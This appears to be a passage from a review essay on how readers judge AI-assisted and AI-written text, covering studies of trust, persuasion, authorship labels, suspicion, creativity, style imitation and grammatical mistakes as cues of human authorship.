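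Readers seem to form these impressions together. A paragraph that states a position firmly and without digressions is clear, and it also makes its writer sound confident and rather extreme. Writers who want only the clarity may find it difficult to separate from the rest.

### Effects on trust and persuasion

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether these impressions change what readers do. They gave 802 new readers 20p for each of four paragraphs and let them pass any part of it to the paragraph's author. The readers understood that the author would receive three times the amount and could send some back, so passing on more money showed more trust. On average, they passed on 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In a separate experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had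 written alone.

Most of this advantage came from the pairs in which the AI had changed readers' impressions most, where it was 2.49p in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion. In the pairs with the smallest changes, it was 0.58p in trust, and there was no significant difference in persuasion. The researchers conclude that the effects come from the distortion rather than from AI assistance itself. That may be right, but they selected these pairs from existing texts instead of randomly varying the amount of distortion. Because AI changes weak writing most, the high-distortion pairs probably contained more poor human paragraphs, which readers may have been less willing to trust or believe.

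### Swapping the labels

None of these readers knew about the AI. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) tested how readers judge a text when they think they know, rightly or wrongly, who wrote it. In August 2024 they had three models that are now well out of date (GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small version of Llama 3.1) rephrase Wikipedia introductions, summarise news articles and write persuasive paragraphs on controversial topics. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw each AI text beside a human one and chose the more readable introduction, the clearer and more relevant summary or the paragraph that supported its argument better.

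One group saw no labels, another saw the correct labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated"), and a third saw those labels swapped. The table shows how often each group chose the text that a human had really written.

| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

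Without labels, workers chose the AI text slightly more often than the human text. Correct labels raised the human text's share by about 15 or 16 percentage points, and swapped labels lowered it by 17 to 22. The preference score of "over 30%" in the paper's abstract is a relative increase (from 48.8% to 64.8%, for example), which makes the effect sound about twice as large as it is in percentage points. The effect is still large, since workers comparing summaries chose the same human texts 61% of the time when the labels were correct and 24% when they were swapped.

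Some of this is probably due to the method. Readers who see two texts of similar quality side by side with opposite labels may use the label as a tie-breaker, especially if they want to finish quickly. Readers of an ordinary email or article rarely have a labelled alternative next to it. The unlabelled comparison was not completely blind, because workers first had to guess which text a human had written. They were wrong about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion and 43% of the time for summaries, but their guesses were related to their preferences.

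Labels have had weaker effects in other experiments. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a probability sample of UK adults saw a text with an AI label and half saw it without one. The label made the content seem less accurate but had few other effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages were almost equally persuasive whether they were unlabelled, credited to a policy expert or credited to an expert AI model. An AI label may therefore lower readers' opinion of a text without making it much less persuasive. The word "expert" in the AI label may also have reassured readers in the second study.

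### Suspicion without a label

Most AI-written text has no label, so readers have to guess whether AI wrote it. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) uses the term "perceptual harms" for the harm people suffer when others suspect them, rightly or wrongly, of using AI. Across three experiments, 940 US adults read press releases supposedly written by freelance marketers. They rated how likely it was that AI had written each one, then rated the quality of the writing and how likely they would be to hire the freelancer.

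Humans had written all the press releases. To make participants suspect AI, the researchers made a few sentences in half of them wordier and replaced common words with rarer ones, so that "friendly villagers" became "affable villagers". In all three experiments, the more strongly participants suspected AI, the lower they rated the quality. They also rated the ideas lower, as well as the sentence structure and grammar. Their reported likelihood of hiring fell from around 75 out of 100 when they were sure a human had written the text to about 40 when they were sure AI had.

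Among freelancers under equal suspicion, quality ratings fell by about the same amount for every group, although the researchers had expected some groups to lose more than others. Participants suspected men more often than women (42% versus 35% of the time) and did not treat Black and white freelancers significantly differently. They suspected freelancers with East Asian names and photos somewhat more than white freelancers, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for writing style.

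These results don't prove that suspicion lowers ratings. Participants may first find a press release dull and then conclude that AI wrote it. The wordier sentences don't settle which comes first, because they changed the writing as well as the level of suspicion. At the same level of suspicion, participants in two of the three experiments still rated the altered versions lower for overall quality. Some of the relationship between suspicion and ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of pompous prose itself.

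### How text appears on the screen

Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the wording or the author. Chatbots usually display their answers gradually, as if someone were typing. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, showed 297 people short creative and professional texts with continuations by GPT-4. Everyone knew that an AI had written the continuation, which appeared at about 160, 600 or 6,000 words per minute, or at 600 words per minute backwards or in random order. The researchers paired texts and presentation styles at random and did not expect the style to affect quality ratings.

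Participants gave the highest ratings to text that appeared at 600 words per minute, slightly faster than most people read. The faster and slower versions came next, followed by text that appeared backwards or in random order. Presentation accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, but some participants described differences in the writing itself. One thought that faster versions "often lacked depth". Another found the random version more creative, although it ended up with the same words as the others. One participant said that slow text gave the illusion that the computer was working harder and so would be more accurate.

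This is a reason for people who compare chatbots on screen to look at finished text instead. It also shows that readers can sincerely believe a quality belongs to the text when it comes from something else, which makes it plausible that labels affect their judgements in the same way.

### Is the label effect a prejudice?

Zhu and colleagues call the label effect a human bias against AI, arguing that preferences changed although the words stayed the same. They looked through a sample of the AI texts for invented facts and did not notice any, so a fear of errors would have been misplaced. They suspect that "human ego" plays a part, because people are reluctant to give up their creative and intellectual superiority to a machine, but they did not test this.

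In the advice experiment in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, AI-written advice had an average quality rating of 4.05, compared with 3.46 for advice written by people. Advice labelled as AI-written averaged 3.60, whoever wrote it, compared with 3.91 for advice labelled as human-written. The AI label therefore lowered ratings by about half as much as AI authorship raised them. If the two effects add up, correctly labelled AI advice would score about 3.9 and correctly labelled human advice about 3.6. Readers who avoided advice because of its AI label would usually end up with worse advice by their own standards.

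The opposing view is that authorship is useful information, because readers can't tell everything about a text from its words. Suppose a reader's own impression of a report is 8 out of 10. She expects reports by people to deserve a 7 and reports by AI a 5, and she gives her own impression three-quarters of the weight and her expectation the rest. She will rate the report 7.75 if she thinks a person wrote it (0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 7) and 7.25 if she thinks AI did (0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 5). The half-point difference is a label effect, but it is a prejudice only if her expectations are wrong or she uses them to judge something she could see for herself.

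*Know Your Author* (2026) points out that people often judge quality by how much work seems to have gone into something, and that an AI label suggests a few seconds' work. When participants in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* explained why their opinion of a writer had fallen, they mentioned a lack of effort and sincerity, and said that AI was inappropriate for the purpose. These may have been their real reasons, but people can also react first and find respectable reasons afterwards. Effort is also only indirect evidence of quality, since a consultant's report that took three weeks is no more useful than an equally good one that took an hour.

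A better reason to care whether AI wrote a text is that nobody may have checked it. Someone who writes a paragraph about a new tax has to think about each sentence, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for it may not have read it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) warns that when AI adds new content to a post, rather than just restyling it, the post can seem more credible although nobody has verified anything. Among YouGov's British respondents, 91% wanted journalists to disclose that AI had written an article without a human editor, and this fell to 80% if an editor had been involved. The small difference suggests that most people also have other reasons for wanting to know.

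Readers may also want someone to be accountable for what they read. A doctor who writes a leaflet with the wrong dose of a medicine can lose her reputation or her job, so she has a reason to get the dose right. A language model has no such reason, but a doctor who puts her name to an AI-written leaflet is as accountable as one who wrote it herself. The objection therefore applies to text that nobody will answer for, rather than to all AI-written text.

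If these arguments are right, the blind rating may sometimes be the mistaken one. Readers in the political experiment credited people with knowledge that a model may have supplied. A fluent, well-informed paragraph used to be fairly good evidence that its writer understood the subject. A reader who doesn't know about the AI will still treat it that way, and a label would correct this.

Which side is right therefore depends on what readers are judging. Zhu and colleagues' rephrasing task is a clear case of bias, because workers only had to say which paragraph was more readable, and they could see that for themselves. Knowing how much effort went into a sentence, or who is accountable for it, doesn't make it easier to follow. But readers can rarely check accuracy from the text alone. In the UK experiment, the label lowered perceived accuracy but had little effect on anything else, as one would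 expect if readers were using it as information. Even so, their expectations about AI's accuracy may be wrong or out of date.

### Separating prejudice from information

To settle this, researchers need to vary more than the label. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a study of reactions to pictures of faces, most earlier label experiments kept the actual source the same, usually a human. These experiments can measure the effect of the label but not of the source. The advice study varied both, so it shows whether a label pushes readers towards or away from the text they would prefer without a label, but not why they react to the label.

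A more revealing experiment would give readers the same text but vary what they are told about its origin. They would be told that either a person or an AI wrote it, and that either nobody checked it or a named editor verified every fact and would answer for any mistakes. If the AI penalty disappears when the checking and accountability are the same, readers were using the label as information about those things, but if it remains, they object to AI authorship itself. Researchers could test the role of effort similarly, by telling readers that the writer spent either two minutes or two hours on the text, with or without AI.

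Asking readers to rate several qualities of the same text would also help. Readers who use the AI label as information should mark the text down more for accuracy than for readability, while a general dislike of AI should lower both ratings. Researchers could then let readers check the facts. A reader who checks ten AI-written summaries in a row and finds them all accurate should stop marking the eleventh down for accuracy, and one who still does is no longer relying on evidence.

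To measure how suspicion of AI use affects quality ratings, researchers would have to create the suspicion without changing the text. They could show everyone the same press release and tell a random half that the freelancer's previous client had complained about AI use. Any difference in the ratings would then come from the suspicion. It would be worth telling a third group that the client had complained about missed deadlines, because people may think less of a freelancer's writing after any complaint.

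## Creativity and personal style

People who say that AI-written text lacks creativity and personal style may mean several things. Some find its ideas and phrases unoriginal. Others think AI texts are too much like one another. A friend may complain that a message doesn't sound like the person who sent it. And some people object that no one had the thought or experience the text describes.

Any of these complaints can be true without the others. A best man's speech may be original and still sound nothing like him. Each of a thousand restaurant reviews may seem lively to a diner who reads only that one, even if they all open by describing the smell of garlic.

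Blind tests can check only some claims about creativity and personal style. When readers rate a poem without knowing who wrote it, their ratings show whether they find it imaginative, but not whether a model took its images from a poet they haven't read. Readers can judge whether a letter sounds like its sender only if they know the sender's writing. To find out whether AI texts resemble one another, researchers have to compare a large number of them. Blind tests can't show whether there is a person behind a text, because they hide the author, but experiments that label texts as human-written or AI-written can show how much readers care about this.

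### Bestsellers and complex books

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey in which about 420 US adults and 280 AI researchers answered questions about which tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. By subjective experience, the survey meant having a point of view of one's own from which one perceives things and feels, for example, pleasure or pain.

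| Task | Public: requires subjective experience | AI researchers: requires subjective experience |
|---|---|---|
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 26% | 16% |
| Write a complex book | 56% | 34% |
| Compose a top 40 song | 24% | 13% |
| Compose evocative music | 46% | 27% |
| Make a blockbuster film | 27% | 19% |
| Make a film that resonates | 51% | 30% |

These figures show whether people thought each task requires subjective experience, not whether they thought AI could do it. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 5%, rising to 60% by 2100. Many of the 56% who thought a complex book requires it therefore probably believed that AI couldn't write one in 2024 but might be able to later. The 68% who thought a bestseller doesn't require subjective experience may not have believed that any existing model could write one.

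Most people thought a machine without feelings could produce books, music and films that sell, but they were much less sure it could produce moving or complex ones.

### Poems without names

In March 2025, Marklová and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview the beginnings of 16 Czech poems and asked it to add one stanza to each. They used its stanzas without selecting or editing them. Some of the poems were contemporary and mostly in free verse, while others were nonsense poems by well-known authors. Each of 126 readers saw 16 stanzas, some by the model and some by the poets. The readers guessed who had written each stanza and rated it on several five-point scales, numbered here from 0 to 4.

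Readers guessed the author correctly 45.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 43.3% to 48.3%), slightly worse than chance. They guessed correctly for 51.4% of the nonsense stanzas but only 40.2% of the modern ones. The table shows the average ratings, grouped by the actual author and by the author readers guessed.

| Rating (0–4) | Written by AI | Written by a human | Believed to be by AI | Believed to be by a human |
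|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Imaginative | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Makes sense | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Readers liked the AI's stanzas better than the poets', but they gave much lower ratings to stanzas they believed were by AI. As with Kadoma and colleagues' press releases, this doesn't show that the belief lowered the ratings. Readers who answered "human" whenever they liked a stanza would produce the same pattern, and a confusing stanza might both get a low rating and make readers suspect that AI wrote it.

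The readers guessed the author before they rated the stanza, but they had already read it and formed an impression, so the guess may have influenced their enjoyment or their enjoyment may have influenced the guess. Marklová and colleagues say that they cannot tell which happened and that both may have. Guessing from enjoyment would explain why readers did worse than chance. If people credit humans with whatever they like, and they like the AI's stanzas better, they will usually be wrong.

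The ratings are weaker evidence that the AI was original. It often added rhymes to modern poems that had none. When it continued a free-verse poem about two old acquaintances who meet in a jellyfish museum, it used rhymes that the researchers compare to clichéd romantic poetry. About 62% of the readers read poetry rarely or never, and some may simply have preferred something familiar. The poets' stanzas may also have suffered more than the AI's from being taken out of their poems. Readers did find the AI's modern stanzas more imaginative than the poets' (2.3 versus 1.8), but the difference for nonsense poems was too small to favor either (2.1 for the AI and 2.3 for the poets).

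Models have quickly become better at writing poetry. According to Marklová and colleagues' review of earlier work, readers generally rated human poems higher than those by GPT-2, a model from 2019. In 2024, Porter and Machery found that non-experts could tell whether a person or an AI had written an English poem only 46.6% of the time, and that they rated poems by GPT-3.5 higher than human poems for beauty and rhythm.

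*Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 144 students at universities in Japan. Each student read six AI haiku mixed with six prize-winning haiku by people, and judged whether a person or an AI wrote each one. They were right 49% of the time when the AI was GPT-5 and 50% when it was Gemini 2.5, compared with 67% for a Japanese version of Llama 2, a much older and smaller model. The study used only 12 haiku from each model, and the researchers discarded any that broke the rules of the form, such as its pattern of five, seven and five sound units.

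On average, the students rated AI and human haiku similarly, and found neither very surprising. Oddi and colleagues then tried to predict the students' guesses from their ratings of qualities such as fluency, wording and overall appeal. Given one haiku that a student had called human and one that a student had called AI, the researchers could use the ratings to pick out the one called human about 79% of the time. The students therefore had a fairly consistent idea of what a human haiku is like, but their ratings predicted whether a guess was correct barely better than chance (51%).

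### Many stories at once

A reader who enjoys one AI story can't tell from it whether others are much the same. *StoryScope* (2026) used 304 narrative features to compare stories written by a person and by five language models from each of 10,272 prompts. The five models' stories clustered tightly, well apart from the human ones. After the researchers edited the stories for style, a program could still tell human and AI stories apart with a score of 93.9%, where 100% is perfect. On a measure of how unusual a story's features are, the average human story was at the 71st percentile and the average AI story at the 49th.

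This is good evidence that AI stories resemble each other in more than favourite words and punctuation. The rarity figures are harder to interpret. They don't measure how good a story is, and five of every six stories came from AI, so if the researchers measured rarity across the whole collection, human stories would have looked unusual partly because there were fewer of them.

The same thing happens with everyday writing. In the political experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance made different writers seem more alike. People who supply their own material don't necessarily avoid this. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants gave a model notes for texts such as an apology letter, listing what they had done wrong and how they would avoid repeating it. Drafts based on one person's notes were no more alike in style than drafts based on different people's notes. If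 Daniel had given the chatbot five bullet points about the birthday dinner, Anna would have received a more specific apology, but probably not one that sounded more like him.

### Labels on stories and poems

Readers who can't recognise an AI story may still care that AI wrote it. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, showed 1,383 Americans short factual and fictional pieces by ChatGPT, credited either to ChatGPT or to "an author". The label made no meaningful difference to ratings. They then repeated the experiment with 1,342 people and poems about impermanence, regret and memory. This time the ChatGPT label lowered ratings of creativity, quality and enjoyment by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations, apparently because of the first-person poems. They suggested that readers object when AI imitates human experience. This is plausible, but the difference between first-person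 and third-person poems was statistically significant only for enjoyment.

Their explanation did not hold up in the 16 experiments, with 27,491 participants, that Raj, Berg and Seamans reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the researchers varied the narrator's perspective, compared poems with prose and replaced human characters with aliens, animals and robots. They also asked some readers to judge coherence and logic instead of art, and gave the software a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. It averaged 6.2%, and the experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

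Readers rated stories just as harshly when they thought a person had written them using AI as a tool. The researchers tested this on both award-winning stories by human writers and stories by ChatGPT. Perceived authenticity explained the lower ratings better than effort or emotional depth did. But this may not explain much, because someone told that ChatGPT wrote a story is almost bound to call it less authentic.

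*Know Your Author* was too small to rule out either the usual 6.2% penalty for stories credited to AI or no penalty at all. In the experiment, 254 people read one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A 6.2% penalty would have lowered the 4.72 average by about 0.29 points. The margin of error for the difference between the two labels was about 0.44 points either way, judging by the published averages and the spread of the ratings.

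Readers typically guessed that a human author had spent 148 minutes on the story and that Claude had spent six. People who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more, but the large drop in perceived effort had little or no effect on the average rating. The average may hide differences between readers, since those with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story by Claude, while AI enthusiasts didn't mind.

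Some of the penalty for disclosing AI use has nothing to do with creativity. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), researchers told some readers that ChatGPT had generated content for an essay or story. These readers gave lower ratings for originality, creativity and emotional authenticity, but also for grammar and vocabulary, which they could judge from the text itself. At least some of them seem to have lowered all their ratings.

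Czech readers liked poems they believed were human more than those they believed were by AI, and much of this gap probably arose because they attributed the poems they disliked to AI. The gap was 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or about 33% of the range. By comparison, the 6.2% penalty in the label experiments is roughly 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, or 5% of the range. Readers may react more strongly to their own suspicions than to a label, but beliefs about authorship would need to have several times their usual effect to produce the whole gap.

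### The writer's own voice

People who write with AI also worry that the result doesn't sound like them. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova, 2025) surveyed 301 freelance writers born in 49 countries, 73% of whom used chatbots. More than 60% named a loss of personal voice, a lack of genuine creativity and repetition among AI's main limitations. One described the texts as "correct yet missing a soul". But about half said AI had not changed their writing style, and nearly half claimed full authorship of work they had written with its help.

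The researchers also asked 36 of the writers to produce an advertisement for a local event with a chatbot, in a language other than English, and then improve it. On average, the final versions were 84% the same as the chatbot's drafts, and 58% of the writers made only minor edits. Their complaints about voice may still have been sincere, since few people expect an event advertisement to reveal its author's personality. Small edits can also matter a lot. A German writer, for example, changed the level of formality because it was wrong for the event.

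All of the writers worked through Toloka, a platform where people write texts for developing AI systems, and one of the researchers works for the company. Novelists might well be more hostile. Ivanova and colleagues cite earlier research on creative writers, who resisted publicly naming AI as a co-author and divided the credit with phrases such as "80% me, 20% AI".

A model's usual style is further from some people's writing than from others'. For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans about writing tools, including autocorrect and ChatGPT. Several were tired of software that "corrected" African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. One expected it to change "fleek", as in "on fleek" (perfect), to "flake". Many still valued the tools for making their writing look more professional.

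Each participant then wrote a piece of gossip as if texting a best friend, and the researchers told ChatGPT to continue it in the same tone and vernacular. One woman gave the result an "A for effort". Another thought it sounded like Black characters in old films from the 1970s and called it "almost disrespectful". A few participants wanted tools that could write in the vernacular, but some felt it belonged to their community and didn't want a machine to use it, however well. The study is too small to show how common either view is.

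Writers can also feel that a text is theirs even when it doesn't sound like them. In *TombWriter* (2026), a participant who wrote stories with AI said that a writer's style is "lost almost entirely" but that the story is still the writer's own, because the premise and characters are. According to earlier research reviewed in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), people generally feel less ownership of a text the less of it they write, but they value different parts of it. Academic writers care most about their ideas, while creative writers care about the language. A chemist may therefore be more willing than a novelist to let a model reword her work.

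### Imitating an author

In the studies described so far, the models had seen little or nothing of the writer's own work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether seeing more of it would help. The researchers asked writers from leading US creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a ChatGPT model on that author's complete works.

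Twenty-eight trained writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared a human passage with an AI passage, both unlabeled, and chose the better imitation and the better piece of writing. The trained writers never judged their own passages.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
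| Instructions only: better writing | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned: better writing | 58% | 70% |

The study gives the percentages for the fine-tuned model. The other percentages are estimates from its odds ratios, which make the preferences sound more extreme than percentages do. For example, the odds ratio of 8.16 for the trained writers' style choices after fine-tuning corresponds to choosing the AI 74% of the time.

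When given only instructions, the models disappointed the trained writers but not the general readers, who may not have noticed or minded the clichés. General readers also agreed with one another much less than the trained writers did. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text. Detection software caught 97% of the AI passages written before fine-tuning but only 3% of those written after it. Language models can therefore avoid a generic style, and people who have only seen a chatbot's usual prose may underestimate what the same kind of model can do.

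But the study compared the AI with other imitators, not with Han Kang or Rushdie themselves. A writer who has spent years developing her own style may not be at her best in someone else's. The results show that a fine-tuned model can imitate an author better than another trained writer can, but not that it can write as well as the author or say anything new in the author's style.

### A model trained on one person's letters

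Suppose Ruth has written to her sister Miriam every month for forty years and kept copies. She fine-tunes a model on the letters, gives it news of her knee operation and her garden, and posts the letter it generates. The letter has Ruth's dry jokes and long sentences, and Miriam notices nothing unusual.

It isn't certain that a model could do this today. Ruth's letters, of which there are about 480, total around 190,000 words if they average 400 each. Chakrabarty and colleagues' smallest training set was around 650,000 words, judging by their costs and assuming the model went through the books only once. Within the range they tested, models did not imitate authors with more text any better, but Ruth's letters may fall below that range. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models still struggled to imitate ordinary people's emails and blogs from a few examples, although fine-tuning on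 hundreds of letters should work better. *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (2026) notes that people also write differently to different recipients, but all of Ruth's letters are to Miriam.

A more likely problem is repetition. When Oddi and colleagues tried to fine-tune models on thousands of haiku, the models tended to memorise patterns from the training poems, so the researchers gave up fine-tuning and used examples instead. Ruth's model might tell Miriam about the neighbour's goat for the third time. Ruth may repeat herself too, and Miriam wouldn't stop reading her letters because they were unoriginal.

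If the model works, the letter sounds like Ruth rather than a chatbot, and the complaint about personal style fails. Miriam could check this by trying to pick the letter out of a pile of Ruth's real ones. Ruth might feel that she had written it herself. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), suggestions matched to a writer's style increased the sense of ownership by about 0.43 points, and writers also used more of the AI's text.

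The complaint that nobody takes responsibility for the letter is harder to answer. If the model adds that the pain keeps Ruth awake at night when she never told it that, it has made up a fact about her in her own voice. She can correct this by reading the letter carefully and removing anything untrue. She would then take responsibility for every statement in it, as if she had dictated the facts to a secretary.

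Miriam learns more than facts from her sister Ruth's letters. She has noticed that Ruth mentions their mother's roses when she is unhappy, though Ruth has never realised it. A model drafting a letter for Ruth mentions the roses because they appear in thirty of her old letters. Ruth sees nothing wrong with the sentence and leaves it in, and Miriam phones to ask what has happened. A stiff letter in a chatbot's usual style would not have misled Miriam, because she would not have looked for her sister's mood in it.

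## Correct grammar and the signs people look for

Readers used to take spelling mistakes as a sign that a writer was careless or poorly educated, but some now see them as a sign of a human writer. It is unclear how many people think this way, partly because people disagree about whether AI makes mistakes.

### What counts as correct

Spelling and sentence structure clearly count as grammatical correctness, but idiom, meaning the phrases native speakers would use, is a borderline case. "I made a party for my birthday" breaks no rule of English syntax, but native speakers say "had" or "threw". People who say that AI writes grammatically may or may not mean that it also gets idiom right.

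A sentence can be grammatical and still be false or make no sense. Ivanova and colleagues had freelance writers improve event advertisements written by chatbots, and a grammar checker would probably have missed three of the problems they fixed. A Ukrainian writer replaced a phrase that seemed nonsensical, a Swahili writer changed one whose literal meaning didn't fit the context, and another writer corrected a mistake about regional food customs during Ramadan.

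### English and other languages

Most respondents in the Google survey said that AI makes typos and grammatical errors at least sometimes, but someone who had seen only one such error could agree with that.

Most of the freelance writers agreed that AI struggles with grammar and idiom outside English, though 22% saw no difference. They also rated AI's overall performance in other languages against a fixed score of 10 for English. French averaged 8.5 (from 24 writers), German 8.0 (25), Arabic 7.6 (16) and Swahili 7.3 (8). Yoruba scored 4 and Nigerian Pidgin 2, but only one writer rated each. Ivanova and colleagues collected these scores before major multilingual updates to the models, so they may understate how well the models of late 2026 perform.

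Some beliefs about AI's grammar aren't based on experience. Nearly half of the multilingual writers used AI only in English, and 60% of those had never tried it in another language. A few wrongly assumed that chatbots didn't support Swahili, Turkish or Bulgarian. Such assumptions can also mislead readers. The AI text in the Czech study was largely correct, and people who doubted AI's grammar were worse at recognising it, at least without feedback.

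### Misleading clues in online profiles

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), first published a few months before ChatGPT's release, examined how readers interpret grammatical mistakes. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants read profiles like those on job applications, dating sites and Airbnb. People had written some of the profiles, and language models that are now long out of date had generated the others. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source only 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers or telling them after each profile whether they had been right made little difference.

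However, they agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by guessing at random. To find out what ideas they shared, the researchers had 1,300 other people mark profiles that were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. The table shows how each problem changed the odds that readers would attribute a profile to AI, and the odds that AI had actually written it.

| Problem in the profile | Odds that readers suspected AI | Odds that AI wrote it |
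|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical mistakes | +5% | −15% |

Readers correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI, and someone who relied on these alone would have been right about 59% of the time. But readers also took grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual word combinations as signs of AI, when all three were more common in profiles written by people. Mentions of family and the word "I" made a profile seem human, although AI profiles contained them just as often.

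These shared ideas made readers easy to fool. When researchers selected AI profiles that matched these ideas, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people wrote.

Grammatical mistakes had a small average effect on participants' judgements, but participants interpreted them in opposite ways. When explaining their judgements, some said that mistakes suggested a poor AI, while others attributed them to human error. Both views were already common in 2022.

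### Do mistakes now suggest a person?

Several commentators think the second view now prevails. In *Does a typo prove you're human?* (Hindi, 2026), Nicole Ellison of the University of Michigan recalls that people in her earlier research on online dating saw typos as a sign of poor education or indifference. She says a typo may now suggest that the writer cared enough to write the message personally. The Atlantic's *The Typo Vibe Shift* reports that some job applicants deliberately add typos to their cover letters. These accounts show that some people hold this view, but not how many recruiters do.

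*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence. Participants read answers to questions such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others, then guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 64% of the time with an early GPT-3.5 model and 71% with its successor. Typos made them more likely to answer "human", which improved their accuracy because the models rarely made any.

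The researchers then had another model shorten the first model's answers and add typos until they were about as common in the AI answers as in the human ones. Typos no longer helped readers tell the two apart, but a new group of readers still took them as a sign of a person, though less strongly than before.

This result and the one from 2022 don't show that opinion has reversed, because the models that wrote these answers also date from 2022 and the two studies measured different things. The same reader could take a typo as a sign of a human writer, because it looks like a slip of the finger, and a garbled sentence as a sign of a machine, because it may look like a failure to understand language.

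Other recent studies don't show a clear reversal either. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), readers with little experience of AI writing still expected people to be more grammatical than AI, while experienced readers correctly expected the opposite. Only four readers were inexperienced, but they made the same mistake that Jakesch and colleagues had found.

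For *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 74 surveys from high school and university students in Vermont between June and October 2026. Some students said that AI writing contains "foolish and simple mistakes", while others recognised it by its lack of mistakes. One described its grammar as extremely formal and also full of errors. The researchers don't report how many students held each view, and the students don't represent young Americans in general. Still, their answers suggest that not everyone now takes mistakes as a sign of a human writer.

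People trying to make a text look human don't necessarily add mistakes either. In the master's thesis *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) had participants edit news articles to make them more convincingly human, each starting from the previous person's version. The error rate rose only slightly, in the early rounds, while the vocabulary became steadily less varied. This is weak evidence about typos in general, because a typo in a news article looks out of place whether a person or an AI wrote it.

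The belief that mistakes suggest a human writer is clearly common in 2026, but so is the belief that they suggest AI, as it was in 2022. The first belief has probably become more common relative to the second, since people who use current models see few spelling mistakes in their output. Proving this would require showing the same texts, with and without mistakes, to comparable readers several years apart, and nobody seems to have done so.

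### Too correct for the occasion

The disagreement makes more sense if readers are judging whether a text suits its setting. Morgenstern and colleagues compared the students with Wikipedia editors, who had flagged 11,882 suspected AI texts and given reasons for about half. The students thought AI sounded neutral and unemotional, while the editors thought it sounded promotional and too enthusiastic. Each group was suspicious of a tone that didn't suit its setting, since friends expect some feeling from each other and an encyclopedia is supposed to have none.

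Whether correct grammar looks like a sign of AI also depends on the kind of writing. One student was suspicious of "grammar stuff you do not need for texting someone". A semicolon may look like AI in a text message about being late for the cinema, but it would seem normal in a solicitor's letter. A misspelt word may make the message seem more human, though it would look careless in the letter.

Most of the students who mentioned the em dash agreed about it, which was rare among the signs they mentioned. Writers also seem to know that it is seen as a sign of AI. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, participants who edited AI drafts to match their own style removed 23% of the 254 em dashes but seldom removed words associated with AI.

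### How much a mistake proves

Knowing that AI makes fewer grammatical mistakes than people doesn't help much in telling who wrote a single short text. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, annotators found grammatical problems in 19.6% of the human profiles and 14.8% of the AI ones. If half of all profiles are written by people and half by AI, a profile with a problem has a 57% chance of being human (19.6 / (19.6 + 14.8)), and one without a problem has a 51% chance of being AI (85.2 / (85.2 + 80.4)).

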